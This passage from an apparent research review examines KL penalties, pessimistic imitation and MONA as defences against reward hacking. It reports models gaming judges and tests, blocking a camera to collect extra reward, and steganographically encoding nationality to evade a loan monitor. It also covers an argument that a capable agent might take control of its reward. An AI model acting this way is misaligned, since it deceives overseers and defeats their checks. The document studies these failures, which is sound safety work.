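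Their remedy was itself a KL penalty. It compares the model with a copy of its own current policy, made by deleting the least likely words and sharing their probability among the rest. The penalty applies only when training is about to make an unlikely but plausible word even less likely. With it, a 14-billion-parameter model averaged 60.2% on five mathematics tests, 2.7 points above the best earlier method. So a KL penalty can protect exploration if it compares the model with a suitable policy, but this one does nothing to keep the model near its original base policy, let alone near human practice.

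Developers who drop the usual penalty keep other restrictions. Most use clipping, which limits how much a single update can change the policy. With the usual limit of 20%, a word that has a 1% chance of coming next can rise to about 1.2% in one update. DAPO's developers relaxed the limit to 28% because the lower one made it hard for rare words to become more likely. But clipping doesn't limit the total change over many updates. Even at 20%, a word that starts at 1% could pass 90% after 25 updates.

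Training can fail altogether without restrictions of this kind. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026), a method with no clipping collapsed within 120 to 180 steps, although a strong enough KL penalty could stabilise it. In another run, with a weak penalty of 0.001, the reward on an arithmetic puzzle fell to zero around step 900. The researchers argue that the penalty limits the average change in the policy but misses the few answers that cause extreme updates. Their own method, which filters out those updates, trained smoothly and reached a higher reward with no penalty. If they are right, developers can drop the penalty with little loss once they have a more precise way to keep training stable.

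### When the penalty helps and when it hurts

Xu et al. and Ackermann et al. each tested the KL penalty with more than one kind of reward, so their results are the most useful evidence on how it affects performance.

Xu and colleagues built what they call a pessimistic reward model, meant to be safe to optimise without restraint. They began with an ordinary reward model and repeatedly used it to pick the best of 64 answers. They then trained it to score the picked answers lower, relative to ordinary ones, while still predicting the human choices in its data. This training lowers high scores that the data don't support and mostly preserves those with good support.

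With this model as the proxy, the KL penalty lowered the share of comparisons the trained model won from 40.8% to 36.0%. The policy trained without the penalty was 114 nats from the base policy, while the one trained with it was only 12 nats away, so the penalty was ruling out good answers because they were unusual.

Ackermann and colleagues trained small models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and rewarded them using either a fixed rule or another small language model to check their final answers. The judge model could see the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. Models trained without any restraint learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags.

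They also tried replacing the KL penalty with gradient regularisation, which penalises steep gradients. A gradient is steep when a slight change to the policy would change the reward sharply. A hack often depends on some peculiar feature of the output, so a small change to the policy loses the reward, whereas a good answer tends to stay good when its wording varies. Gradient regularisation therefore steers training towards policies whose reward is less fragile, however far they are from the base policy.

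| Source of the reward | Model size (parameters) | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model, summaries (Xu and colleagues) | 1 billion | 7.2% | 40.2% | – |
| Pessimistic reward model, summaries (Xu and colleagues) | 1 billion | 40.8% | 36.0% | – |
| Reward model, general instructions (Ackermann and colleagues) | 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
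| Fixed rule, mathematics (Ackermann and colleagues) | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Fixed rule, mathematics (Ackermann and colleagues) | 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Model as judge, mathematics (Ackermann and colleagues) | 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Model as judge, mathematics (Ackermann and colleagues) | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The figures are win rates for summaries and instructions, and accuracy for mathematics. The penalty improved true performance by as much as 54 points where the proxy was easy to exploit, but lowered it by between half a point and eight points where the proxy was hard to exploit. The half-point difference comes from single runs and could easily be noise.

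Judging by this evidence, a KL penalty's effect on capability depends mainly on the quality of the reward. As developers build better rewards, the penalty prevents fewer hacks but blocks just as many good unusual answers, so its net effect on capability should get worse.

Comparing the KL penalty with no restraint at all may also make the penalty look better than it is. Gradient regularisation beat it in every one of these tests, by 3 to 17 points. A developer who wants protection against reward hacking, and doesn't care about familiarity, gives up that much by choosing the KL penalty. A pessimistic reward beat an ordinary reward with a penalty less consistently. It scored 40.8% against 40.2% on summaries, and 98.3% against 91.8% on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone.

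All these models are tiny by current standards. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that gradient regularisation could favour a hack that happens to be robust. Neither substitute keeps a model's plans familiar to people. A policy 114 nats from its base may write excellent summaries, but nobody could have predicted them from the base policy.

Even verifiable rewards can be gamed to some extent. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a model on harder mathematics problems, using a fixed rule to score its answers and no regularisation, it improved on all of them at first. After 250 steps, it began to get worse at the hardest problems, apparently because the easy ones offered quicker rewards. With gradient regularisation, it improved on both the easy and the hard problems.

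The KL penalty limits how much training changes a policy, but not the direction of the change. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that the penalty guarantees a low rate of hacking only if the base policy rarely hacks and the trained policy stays close to it. If the base policy already hard-codes answers to pass tests, the penalty does nothing to discourage this.

### Does training go beyond what the base model can do?

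Researchers disagree about whether training on verifiable rewards teaches a model anything new or only makes it more reliable at things it could already do. The answer affects how much a KL penalty that keeps the model close to its base policy can limit performance.

The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each of 80 problems in a set of 100, and never solves the other 20. After training, it has a 90% chance on 60 problems and never solves the other 40. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 54% and the base model 4%. With 100 attempts, the trained model solves 60% and the base model about 80%, so training has narrowed what the model can do while making it far more useful.

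Yue and colleagues reported a reversal of this kind in 2025. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Dymetman cites two other studies with similar findings and takes them to suggest that training mostly concentrates probability on a few solutions the base model already had. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) reaches much the same conclusion.

Some of the evidence in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* supports the same conclusion. DeepSeek's R1-Zero had impressed people when it began to stop and check its own work during training, sometimes with an "Aha". The researchers found the same behaviour in the base model before any reinforcement learning. They also found that a small Llama model gained little from reinforcement learning unless they first trained it on more mathematical text.

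Researchers at NVIDIA argued the opposite in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a small model for much longer than usual and reported that it solved some problems its base model never solved, no matter how many attempts the base model had. They kept a KL penalty but periodically reset its reference, replacing the frozen base policy with the current policy and measuring divergence from there.

Resets greatly weaken the penalty's tie to the original model. Ackermann and colleagues show that ten rounds of training with a penalty of 0.1 have the same theoretical optimum as one round with a penalty of 0.01. In their summarising experiments, resets raised one model's win rate from 62% to 78%, and no fixed penalty, however weak, did as well. They think the long rounds help by leading the policy to less fragile solutions. However, resets made no difference to the largest Qwen model on summarising, and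 on general instructions they sometimes did worse than an ordinary penalty. If ProRL's model did leave its base model's range, it did so under a penalty that no longer tied it to that base model.

The dispute is partly about what counts as outside a language model's range. A model gives every possible text some probability, so no answer is strictly outside its range. But an answer it would give once in a trillion attempts is outside its range in practice, and researchers who sample 1,000 answers will set a different cutoff from those who sample a million.

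How much a KL penalty limits performance depends on how rarely the base model produces good answers. To give only correct answers, a policy needs a KL divergence from the base model of at least 3 nats on a problem the base model solves 5% of the time, and at least 13.8 nats on one it solves once in a million attempts.

Suppose a correct answer earns one point and the KL penalty coefficient is 0.1. The best policy under that penalty multiplies the starting model's odds of a correct answer by e^(1/0.1), or about 22,000. Its success rate rises to 99.9% on a problem the starting model solves 5% of the time, but to only 2% on a problem the starting model solves one time in a million. If Yue and colleagues are right that training mostly helps with the first kind of problem, a moderate penalty should reduce the gains very little. But if NVIDIA's researchers are right, the penalty removes almost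 all of the gain on the problems where training adds something new. An average score over ordinary test problems could fail to show this loss.

The calculation describes an ideal end point, and real training can behave quite differently. In theory a penalty of 0.001 should have little effect, but Skywork's engineers saw one pull their model back to its starting point. Even without a penalty, a model can't learn from a one-in-a-million answer until it produces one.

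Removing the penalty may itself contribute to the narrowing. A reward that only marks answers right or wrong gives the same top score to a model that always produces one correct solution and to a model that produces fifty. Dymetman shows that, in theory, adding a very weak KL penalty favours the model that keeps all the base model's correct solutions in their original proportions. Real networks can't match those proportions exactly while always being correct, and a weak penalty can then favour a policy that gains a little accuracy but loses most of the variety. In Dymetman's example, one policy is right 93% of the time and preserves the original mix of solutions, while another is right 98% of the time but gives the same solution in 88% of cases. Once the penalty is weak enough, the second policy scores higher.

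*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a way to keep the variety without losing accuracy. It splits the KL divergence into changes in three things: how often the model is right, the mix of correct answers, and the mix of wrong ones. An ordinary penalty applies to all three, so the best policy under it is always less accurate than it could be, unless the base policy was already perfect. The researchers, from the Chinese company Meituan and Nanyang Technological University, penalize only changes in the mix of correct answers. They report a better balance between learning new tasks and retaining old ones than existing penalties achieve.

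This suggests that much of the measured performance loss comes from penalising the model for moving away from its mistakes. A developer can preserve a model's range of good solutions without preserving those mistakes. But the method relies on the automatic check to identify correct answers, so it protects hacks that pass the check as well as real solutions.

### The base policy is not a person

In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the base policy had learned from answers written by people, so distance from that policy was somewhat related to distance from human practice. That relationship is weaker in newer models.

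NAVER trained *HyperCLOVA X THINK* partly on text written by its own models, including long chains of reasoning that its developers filtered for quality. The base policy in Skywork's test was a Qwen model trained to imitate the output of DeepSeek's R1, which was itself a product of reinforcement learning. The penalty therefore pulled Skywork's model back towards habits learned from another AI.

The performance losses measured so far therefore come from staying near a particular trained model. Staying near what people do could reduce performance more, if the base policy has already picked up useful methods that people don't use. It could also reduce performance less, because the penalty may forbid some ordinary human work. For example, a model trained on R1's long, self-correcting solutions might give a very low probability to the three-line proof that a mathematician would write, and the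 KL penalty for writing it would then be large.

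## Does staying close to a human imitator buy safety?

A developer who gives up performance to keep a model near its base policy expects some protection in return. Cohen and colleagues argue that the usual reason for expecting it fails for a sufficiently capable AI, even if everyone in the training data behaved impeccably. That reason is that a model trained to imitate people will almost never do what people would never do, so a policy close to the imitator will almost never do it either.

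### Close to the imitator, far from the person

Suppose a records clerk would never delete the archive. A model that imitates the clerk can't rule out deletion, so it gives it a probability of one in 1,000. By the usual standard this is an excellent imitation, because the KL divergence from the clerk to the model is only 0.001 nats. Now suppose another AI, trained to stay close to the imitator, deletes the archive one time in 100. Its divergence from the imitator is 0.014 nats, which is within almost any limit, but its divergence from the clerk is infinite.

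This can happen because training penalises an imitator heavily for giving a low probability to something people do, but hardly at all for giving a small probability to something they never do.

Cohen and colleagues build a four-step argument on this. In a situation unlike anything in its data, a careful imitator can't rule much out, so it gives some probability to acts that the people it imitates would never commit. It is especially slow to rule out simple behaviour, such as repeating one action forever, because Occam's razor favours simple explanations of how someone will act. An optimiser can search these possibilities for one that earns a high reward and make it likely with only a small KL divergence from the imitator. Finally, policies that earn nearly the highest possible reward tend to be simple, in the sense that a short program can specify them. For example, "find whatever earns the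 most reward and do it" is a short instruction, even if the behaviour it produces is elaborate.

The researchers treat nearly maximal reward as a bad sign in itself, because a capable agent might get it by taking control of whatever computes the reward. If they are right, staying close to the imitator protects least against the behaviour that designers most need to prevent.

### Why more data helps so slowly

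Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealised imitator that uses Solomonoff induction. The imitator considers every computer program that could explain the behaviour it has seen and halves a program's initial weight for each extra bit of length.

Every program that might describe the human has a longer twin that behaves identically until some event happens for the first time, then pursues reward. If the extra code takes Δ bits, the twin starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight. Both programs fit all data from before the event equally well, so the twins keep their share of the weight until then. A policy that switches to pursuing reward when the event happens therefore has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most Δ · ln 2 nats.

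Their Theorem 1 is that after any unprecedented event, some policy earns nearly the highest possible reward while staying within a KL limit. The limit is set by the length of the shortest program that describes the event, the reward and the target score. It doesn't depend on how long the policy runs afterwards, how well the humans behaved or how much data the imitator has seen. An agent with a KL budget for its whole lifetime could imitate people without using any of the budget until something new happens, then use all of it.

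More data helps only by using up simple unprecedented events. Once the imitator has seen people act in a thunderstorm, the first thunderstorm can no longer trigger the switch, and the simplest event still to come may be a little more complicated. But there are always more simple events to come. For example, the trillionth second of operation is more than 30,000 years away but takes only a few words to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, even the logarithm of the logarithm, so the safe KL budget can grow no faster. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

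The theorem shows that a dangerous policy exists within the budget, but not that training would find it. The budget may also be large. If the extra code took 1,000 bytes, the budget would be about 5,500 nats, far more than developers allow for a single answer. Its size is less reassuring for an agent that runs for a long time, because an allowance of 0.01 nats per token (a word fragment that language models read and write) adds up to 10,000 nats over a million tokens.

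### The teacher who stopped talking

Real language models aren't Solomonoff inductors, so Cohen and colleagues tested whether one could be led astray in a similar way. One copy of Mixtral-8x7B, an open model now about three years old, played a student, and another copy, trained by reinforcement learning, played the teacher. A small sentiment classifier scored each student reply from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more positive replies, and the teacher received that score as its reward. Mixtral without the reinforcement learning served as the base policy.

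The researchers first tried an ordinary KL penalty but couldn't find a strength that worked. A weak penalty stopped constraining the teacher once it found a high-reward strategy, and a stronger one kept the teacher from learning anything. So they built a policy that could not exceed a fixed KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for a 256-token conversation.

With a KL limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply was scored as neutral, worth 0.5 points. Empty turns take up little space, so the teacher could collect these points many times before the conversation ended. It even switched from double to single spacing to fit more in. Most of the KL divergence came at the beginning, because the base model predicts more empty turns once a transcript contains several. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher couldn't force silence every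 time, but it used nearly all 10 nats trying.

GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts and judged the base model better than the 10-nat teacher in 84.7% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat teacher in 88.7%. It judged the 10-nat teacher better than the 20-nat one in 82.3%, so the teaching got worse with each increase in the budget.

A budget of 10 nats is enough for a trained policy to always do something that the base policy does in one of every 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. If they are right, the trained teacher was further from human behaviour than from the model of human behaviour, as in the clerk example.

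They also doubled the length of the conversation without raising the divergence budget, halving the average allowed per token. If the divergence per token were what mattered, the teacher should have behaved more normally, but empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. They advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the average per token.

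The experiment did not verify the last step of the researchers' argument. Silence is simple and probably earns the highest reward available, but its simplicity doesn't come from earning that reward. The researchers also discarded one of the four 10-nat runs because that teacher had learned to earn much less reward than the others. The harm they observed was a rude teacher, which is far from a catastrophe. A newer base model might be harder to push into bad behaviour, although a better optimiser would also be more likely to find whatever weaknesses remained.

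### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to keep the KL limit and replace the imitator. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes the replacement, which is designed to underestimate what people might do.

This imitator keeps a set of credible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. In one example, the credible models put the probability of an action at 11%, 15%, 22%, 30% or 44%, so the imitator uses 11%. When the models disagree, the resulting probabilities add up to less than one, and the imitator asks the person to act instead with the remaining probability.

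Cohen and colleagues sum up the new principle as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". If one of the credible models describes the person correctly, the imitator never overestimates how likely the person is to do something, so any policy within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the person. If the clerk would never delete the archive, the imitator gives deletion a probability of zero, and a policy held to any finite KL budget can't delete it.

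The same caution rules out good plans. If, under even one credible model of the city's planners, they would never park ambulances at supermarkets, the AI can't propose doing so, however well it would work. Cohen and colleagues write that they have no roadmap to "A+ performance", only to performance that is non-catastrophic and "decently-superhuman".

The proven guarantees are more modest still, covering only roughly human performance. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, study a related agent that maximises reward while assuming the worst about what it doesn't know. They prove that it eventually does at least as well as its human mentor, and argue only informally that it would do modestly better. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) covers settings where some mistakes can never be undone. Its agent asks for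 help in unfamiliar situations and is guaranteed to perform nearly as well as its mentor.

Asking for help also takes up people's time. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that their imitator asks less and less often, but the bound is extremely loose. They tested it on an imaginary travel agency, where the imitator had to learn the restaurant preferences of three fussy clients from about half a million possible descriptions. If those descriptions start out equally likely, the theorem limits the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking to about 10⁵⁰, but that sum can't exceed 32,768 anyway, because a run has only 32,768 steps. The imitator asked about 487 times per run, and no client left in any of 20 runs. That is encouraging, but no client wanted a recommendation on most steps, and the imitator started with a list that included an exactly correct description, which no one has for a real person.

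The largest obstacle is that nobody knows how to build the pessimistic imitator at a useful scale. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of differently trained models might approximate the credible set, but they are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible, because the group might miss an important possibility.

### Limiting where a policy ends up

Designers could also change how they measure distance from the base policy, but some alternatives are worse than KL divergence. One is total variation distance, which measures the total difference between two sets of probabilities. Cohen and colleagues show that under a cap on this distance, only the actions that maximise the proxy reward become more likely, even if the base policy perfectly copies a trusted person.

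*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) recommends the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. It averages the probability ratios between the policy and the base policy, then subtracts one, whereas KL divergence averages the logarithms of those ratios. Suppose the base policy takes an action one time in a million, and a new policy takes it 1% of the time but otherwise follows the base policy. The action is now 10,000 times more likely, but the KL divergence is only 0.08 nats. The χ² divergence is about 100, roughly the same as for a quantilizer that keeps the top 1% of plans.

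Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to the situations a policy reaches as well as to its actions. In one of their tests, an AI controls the insulin supply of a simulated patient with diabetes, and its proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin each time hardly changes the distribution of actions, but the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty on situations would register this drift.

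Their other tests used similarly flawed proxies. In a traffic simulation, the AI controlled a few cars and earned reward for average speed, so it blocked the motorway on-ramps, which kept the motorway fast and left the other drivers waiting indefinitely. In a simulated pandemic, the proxy left out the political downsides of restrictions. In the fourth test, a language model learned from a small reward model, and a larger reward model stood in for the true reward.

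The table shows the true reward in each test, with higher (less negative) numbers better. The traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Test | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
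| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

Without a penalty, every policy ended up far worse than the one it started from. The χ² penalty prevented this and still allowed about 85% of the improvement achieved by training on the true reward in the traffic and insulin tests, but only 11% in the pandemic test. The KL penalty on actions also kept policies from getting far worse, but it allowed almost no improvement in the insulin and pandemic tests.

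The advantage was small for the language model, where a penalty on situations is equivalent to one on actions because the model gives a single answer. The figures also overstate how well every penalty would work in practice, since the researchers report the strength that gave the highest true reward, which a developer normally couldn't see. In the pandemic test, a KL penalty on situations alone scored −10.24, better than χ² and every other penalty. That suggests much of the benefit comes from applying the penalty to situations, whichever divergence is used. Developers can't calculate this kind of divergence directly, so they have to train a second network to estimate it.

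Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a minimum for the improvement in true reward. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, and measure each gain in standard deviations of its own reward:

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

If r is 0.8 and the proxy follows a bell curve, the guaranteed true gain peaks at about 0.47 standard deviations, when χ² is about 2. By the time χ² reaches 10, the guaranteed gain is almost zero, though the proxy gain is still rising. The true gain could well be larger than the guaranteed one, but a developer who wants proof of improvement has to stay very close to the base policy.

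### When the reward has extreme errors

A KL limit can fail even when the imitator is perfect. Kwa and colleagues proved that when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can get an enormous proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the imitator. They expect a fixed KL limit to make things worse in one respect, because an AI that has reached the limit can still raise its proxy reward by making its hacks more extreme, and the easiest way to do that within the limit is to let the quality of its ordinary answers fall. They conclude that KL penalties can't fully explain why training on human feedback has worked so far.

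*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a family of stricter measures called Rényi divergences. The order-2 divergence is ln(1 + χ²), so it is closely related to the measure Laidlaw and colleagues use. Under a KL penalty of strength 1, a plan that scores 10 points above a threshold gets about 8,000 times as much extra weight as a plan that scores one point above it. Under an order-2 limit with its cut-off at that threshold, it gets 10 times as much.

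Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a proxy reward whose scores they raised to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, which kept the ranking of answers but exaggerated the extremes. They used a stronger reward model as the true reward. The true reward rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but rose and levelled off with Rényi penalties. The same pattern appeared when they trained another model to attack a reward model with meaningless strings of tokens, so reward hacking itself can produce heavy tails. However, they used the same penalty strength throughout, and a Rényi divergence of order 2 or more is never smaller than the KL divergence, so some of the benefit may come from a tighter restriction.

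A developer can also remove the extremes from the reward. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) uses the estimated probability that people would prefer an answer to a reference answer as the reward, so the reward can't exceed one. This works less well where extreme outcomes are real. For example, Kwa and colleagues point out that a stock-trading agent would have no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses if its reward had a ceiling.

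### The exchange rate

Designers can get more protection for the same performance by changing the form of the restriction. On a bell curve of rewards, a χ² limit of similar strictness falls between the KL budget and the 1% quantilizer from the earlier comparison:

| Rule | Largest average gain | Highest possible chance of a disaster that the base policy causes once in a million times |
|---|---|---|
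| KL budget of 4.6 nats | 3.03σ | 38% |
| χ² limit of 99 | 2.75σ | 1% |
| Quantilizer, top 1% | 2.67σ | 0.01% |

For single decisions, giving up so little gain for so much protection looks like a bargain.

But all three rules start from the imitator's probabilities, including its mistakes. If an imitator assigns a 1-in-22,000 chance to an action people would never take, a 1% quantilizer could take that action as often as once in 220 attempts.

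Tightening the budget doesn't necessarily help either. Suppose the imitator would find a brilliant solution once in a million attempts and commit some harmful act once in 22,000. A system needs a budget of 13.8 nats to find the solution every time, which is more than enough to commit the harmful act every time. Cutting the budget to 5 nats limits the solution to 41% of attempts but still allows the harmful act in 57%. A KL budget restricts the rarest behaviour most, whether good or bad, so it protects well only if the imitator is much less likely to commit the harmful acts than the valuable ones.

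## What does training on human approval cost?

People can approve plans they would never have produced, so training on human approval should reduce competitiveness less than a KL penalty or a quantilizer does. How much less depends on how well overseers can judge a step before anyone knows its outcome.

### From approval-directed agents to MONA

In 2014 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed "approval-directed" agents. Such an agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Farquhar and colleagues trace MONA to Christiano's ideas, which they turned into a training method they could test.

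A related idea, process supervision, rewards the individual steps of a solution as well as the final answer. David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, told the podcast host Daniel Filan in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (2025) that some people used to use the term for exactly what MONA does, but that it now usually means rewarding each step and still training on the sum of the rewards. A model trained on the sum can learn to take a step that earns a slightly lower reward if that step sets up a larger reward later, and MONA removes this incentive.

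### Where the foresight comes from

Write r₁ for the reward an action earns immediately, and r₂, r₃ and so on for the rewards of later steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy that makes this sum as large as possible on average:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA drops everything after the first term and adds the overseer's approval, A₁:

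r₁ + A₁

The approval is an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task.

Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces an action that leads to later rewards, even if nobody understands the connection. MONA doesn't use later rewards to reinforce earlier actions. Opening the booking page gives a restaurant-booking agent no immediate reward, so under MONA the agent learns to open it only if an overseer marks this as a useful step. Without approval, it would learn only actions that are rewarded immediately.

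When judging an action, an overseer may spend weeks researching its likely consequences or ask the agent to explain it, but must not wait to see what actually happens. Otherwise, the approval would depend on later rewards, and training would again give the agent an incentive to hack them.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent choosing an action gains only by influencing the current state, reward and approval. An ordinary agent also gains by influencing every later state and reward. A MONA agent therefore still has an incentive to make its present step look better than it is. In the coding experiment described below, it sometimes hard-coded the expected outputs, which the researchers discouraged by penalizing long programs. They accept that such hacks remain a problem because a single step is easier to check than a chain of steps.

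### What the theorems allow

Suppose the city's ambulance planners first choose between building a station and keeping crews moving, and then decide how to run whichever they chose. The table shows how many seconds each combination would save per call.

| First decision | Run as the planners would run it | Run as well as possible |
|---|---|---|
| New station | 60 | 70 |
| Moving crews | 40 | 100 |

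The planners would build the station and save 60 seconds. If they base their approval of each first decision on how they would continue from it, the station gets 60 and the moving crews get 40, so the AI learns to propose the station. The AI is rewarded immediately for the second decision, so it can learn the better way to run a station, which saves 70 seconds. If the approval instead reflected the best possible continuation, the moving crews would get 100 and the AI would save all 100 seconds.

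Farquhar and colleagues prove both results in general. With perfect approval, MONA finds a policy as good as any that ordinary reinforcement learning could find. If approval is based on an expert's estimate of the reward they would earn from each position, MONA does at least as well as the expert from every position. In this example, it beats the planners by 10 seconds. It falls 30 seconds short of the best plan because the planners judged the moving crews by how badly they themselves would manage them.

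The theorems assume exact estimates and perfect training. They also concern the reward the agent trains on, which may be a flawed proxy. If hacking that reward earns the most of it, perfect approval in this sense rewards the hack, so approval that gives up no proxy reward also provides no protection against hacking. A developer could also replace the expert's estimates with estimates based on the improved agent and train again. Repeating this is a standard reinforcement learning method called policy iteration, and it would eventually find the best policy for the proxy, including any hacks.

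### Tests and code

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards. The first was the coding task described earlier, in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote its own tests. The reward for the program also reinforced the choice of tests under ordinary training, but not under MONA.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent responded to a problem that asked for sorted numbers by writing the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and a program that returned the list unchanged. At the same stage, the MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Later in training, the ordinary agent settled on repeating one test and returning a constant. This is why, over ten runs of each method, MONA earned a lower proxy reward but wrote better programs.

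The setup exaggerates how much there was to learn. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer, which left room for training to improve it. It's also unclear how much MONA itself contributed to the result. Filan asked why the agent didn't drift towards trivial tests, since a trivial test can be correct. Lindner answered that the model grading the tests probably scored thorough ones slightly higher, although its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. He added that the agent didn't tend to write trivial tests to begin with. The team never tried a version that rewarded correctness alone.

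### Loans and hidden signals

In the second setting, the agent summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any reference to the applicant's nationality. The researchers invented the data so that cash flow matched the "right" decision 70% of the time and nationality always matched it. A right decision earned one point and a wrong one lost a point. An agent that ignored nationality could therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points, while one that used it could reach 1.

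The ordinary agent scored well above 0.4 and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. One Welsh applicant earned $355 more a year than she spent, and the summary described her finances favourably. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, the summary described an "extremely low margin". Swapping nationalities across the whole set made the ordinary agent's score fall sharply.

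Farquhar and colleagues found that the first version of this trick needed little coordination, since an untrained copy of the model also responded to the tone. Later the agent became better than the copy at reading its own signals. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so mentioning nationality earned a reward, but the agent still hid it. They suspect the model tended to avoid mentioning nationality even before training.

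MONA scored about 0.4, and swapping nationalities made no difference. It lost as much as 0.6 points on the proxy, but this was no loss by the designers' standards because they didn't want nationality to count.

But MONA would have lost the same points if the hidden signal had been legitimate. If an odd spending pattern predicted repayment but no overseer knew about it, a MONA agent would have no incentive to include it in its summary, however useful it was for the decision. Even familiar information could be left out. The applications in this experiment were short and the summaries had no length limit, so the agent could repeat everything that looked relevant. Lindner told Filan that long applications and short summaries would probably have reduced performance. Lindner suggested having an overseer check that each summary contained all the relevant facts.

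### The camera and the boxes

The third setting was a puzzle with two boxes on a four-by-four grid. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, at which point a camera detects the box and ends the game. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can push both boxes into the hole. The proxy reward gives a point for each box. The true reward gives a point for the first box and deducts one for the second, so the hack earns two points under the proxy reward but zero under the true reward, ignoring a small penalty for each move.

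The researchers based approval on a policy that always solved the puzzle as intended, calculating how much reward it would go on to earn from each position. That policy only ever pushed in one box, so blocking the camera didn't help it and earned no extra approval.

The researchers then varied the optimisation horizon from one move, which is MONA, to the full 50, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. With accurate approval and a horizon of one, the agent always did what the designers intended. As the horizon grew, it began to hack the reward by blocking the camera, first from starting positions where this took only a few moves and eventually from all of them.

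Adding random errors to the approval made the agent incompetent at very short horizons, because it had to look further ahead to correct the bad advice. The errors hardly changed the horizon at which hacking began, so they narrowed the range of safe and useful horizons but did not eliminate it. Lindner described that range as something like 5 to 15 moves. In a version where blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent could look further ahead before it started to hack.

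Removing the approval altogether also meant the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the puzzle, but it hacked less than an agent with very inaccurate approval.

In another test, the researchers started with a neural network that always hacked. Training it with MONA stopped the hacking and taught it the intended solution. This suggests that MONA removes the reward for hacking, and doesn't merely make the agent less likely to discover the hack.

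These experiments provide better evidence about safety than about capability. The policy that supplied the approval already knew the solution, so the agent had no chance to surpass its overseer. Lindner also acknowledged that random errors are a mild kind of error. A human overseer is more likely to make the same mistake repeatedly, which is dangerous if that mistake happens to favour the first step of a hack.

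A fourth setting produced no clear result. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried various ways of colluding, including hiding their spending limits in their opening bids. But they ended up bidding against each other up to those limits, just as MONA agents did, so there was no lasting collusion for MONA to prevent.

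### Choosing how far ahead to look

The camera puzzle shows that MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning are two ends of a scale. With a horizon of M, training counts the next M rewards and uses approval to estimate the value of everything after them. Unlike a discount, which gradually reduces the weight of distant rewards, the horizon cuts them off completely at a chosen point. A longer horizon usually makes the agent more capable and gives it more opportunity to hack the reward.

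No one can prove that this always holds, only that it usually does. For example, one path might give rewards of 1, then −10, then 100, while another gives −1, then 10, then −100.

| Rewards counted | First path | Second path | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | −1 | First |
| Two | −9 | 9 | Second |
| All three | 91 | −91 | First |

Looking two steps ahead gives a far worse result than looking one step ahead, because the first step alone happens to predict the final outcome better than the first two together. An agent could likewise carry out a long hack without planning it, if every stage happened to look good over a short horizon. Farquhar and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, but because it is possible, they could not prove that a short horizon rules out long hacks.

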